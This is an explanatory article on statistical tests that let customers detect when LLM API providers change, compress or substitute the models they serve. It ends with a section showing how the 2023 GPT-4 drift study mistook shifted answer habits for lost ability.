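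The test counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. Suppose two replies from the same set match in 12 positions on average, and a reply from one set matches a reply from the other in 9. The measure of difference is

12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

If both sets came from the same model, the result would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 could be due to chance, the customer shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates each time. If the shuffled results rarely reach 6, the models probably differ.

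With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarks and several kinds of compression that make a model cheaper to run. It was much less likely to detect a small reduction in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 API services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each test cost less than $1. Eleven services gave replies that did not match those from Meta's published weights, far more than false alarms would explain. Liang co-founded one of the companies tested, Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers did not share the results with the company before publication.

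Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper test for APIs that reveal the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of those probabilities. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares their averages and uses shuffling to see whether the difference is larger than chance. The researchers tried three methods on 290 altered versions of five small models:

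| Method | Chance of scoring a changed model above an unchanged one | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking log probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Comparing replies, as in Model Equality Testing | 67.0% | $146 |

The altered versions were deliberately similar to the originals. Tracking log probabilities could detect even a single step of fine-tuning, but all three methods had trouble with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning.

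Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 API services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. One provider, Nebius, replied that it made changes regularly, but none of the providers contacted gave details, so the researchers couldn't confirm how many alarms were correct. One change probably affected only how the software converted tokens into text.

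Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two next tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which one it picks. The study reports accuracy similar to that of the next best text-only method, at a thirtieth of the cost.

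Tests like these are poor at catching faults that affect only a small share of requests. Chauvin and colleagues compared 24 requests with the next 24. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a batch of 24 would have about an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a single misrouted request would hardly change the average.

Newer tests check whether a provider has secretly substituted another model, and some can detect a substitution that affects only part of the traffic. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few hundred requests are enough to detect a provider that answers 10% of them with a different model. The test also stayed within its false alarm limit for all 26 honest services examined. *KBF* (2026) tests resellers by comparing their model's knowledge with the official version's. It detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms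 in 16 controls, though 16 clean results are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 17%.

A customer with a trusted local copy of the model can also use its probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that typically generates 100 replies on the local copy for each API reply, then checks where the API reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

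Cai and colleagues found tests of this kind unreliable when the substitute closely resembles the original, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). The paper adds that a service can drift without any substitution, when the provider changes its configuration but keeps the model's name. Published safety tests may then no longer describe what users receive. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises the same problem for documents that companies use to show compliance.

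### When a changed habit looks like lost ability

A test that detects a change doesn't show that the model has become worse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy on whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took the paper as proof that the model had declined.

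But every number in that test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither could reliably distinguish the two. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, both versions would have scored about 50%, and there would have been no apparent collapse in accuracy.

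The study also reported that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test ran the marks along with the code. Removing them first would have shown whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The change would still have been a real regression for a developer whose product ran the answers directly, but a line of code to strip the marks could have fixed it.
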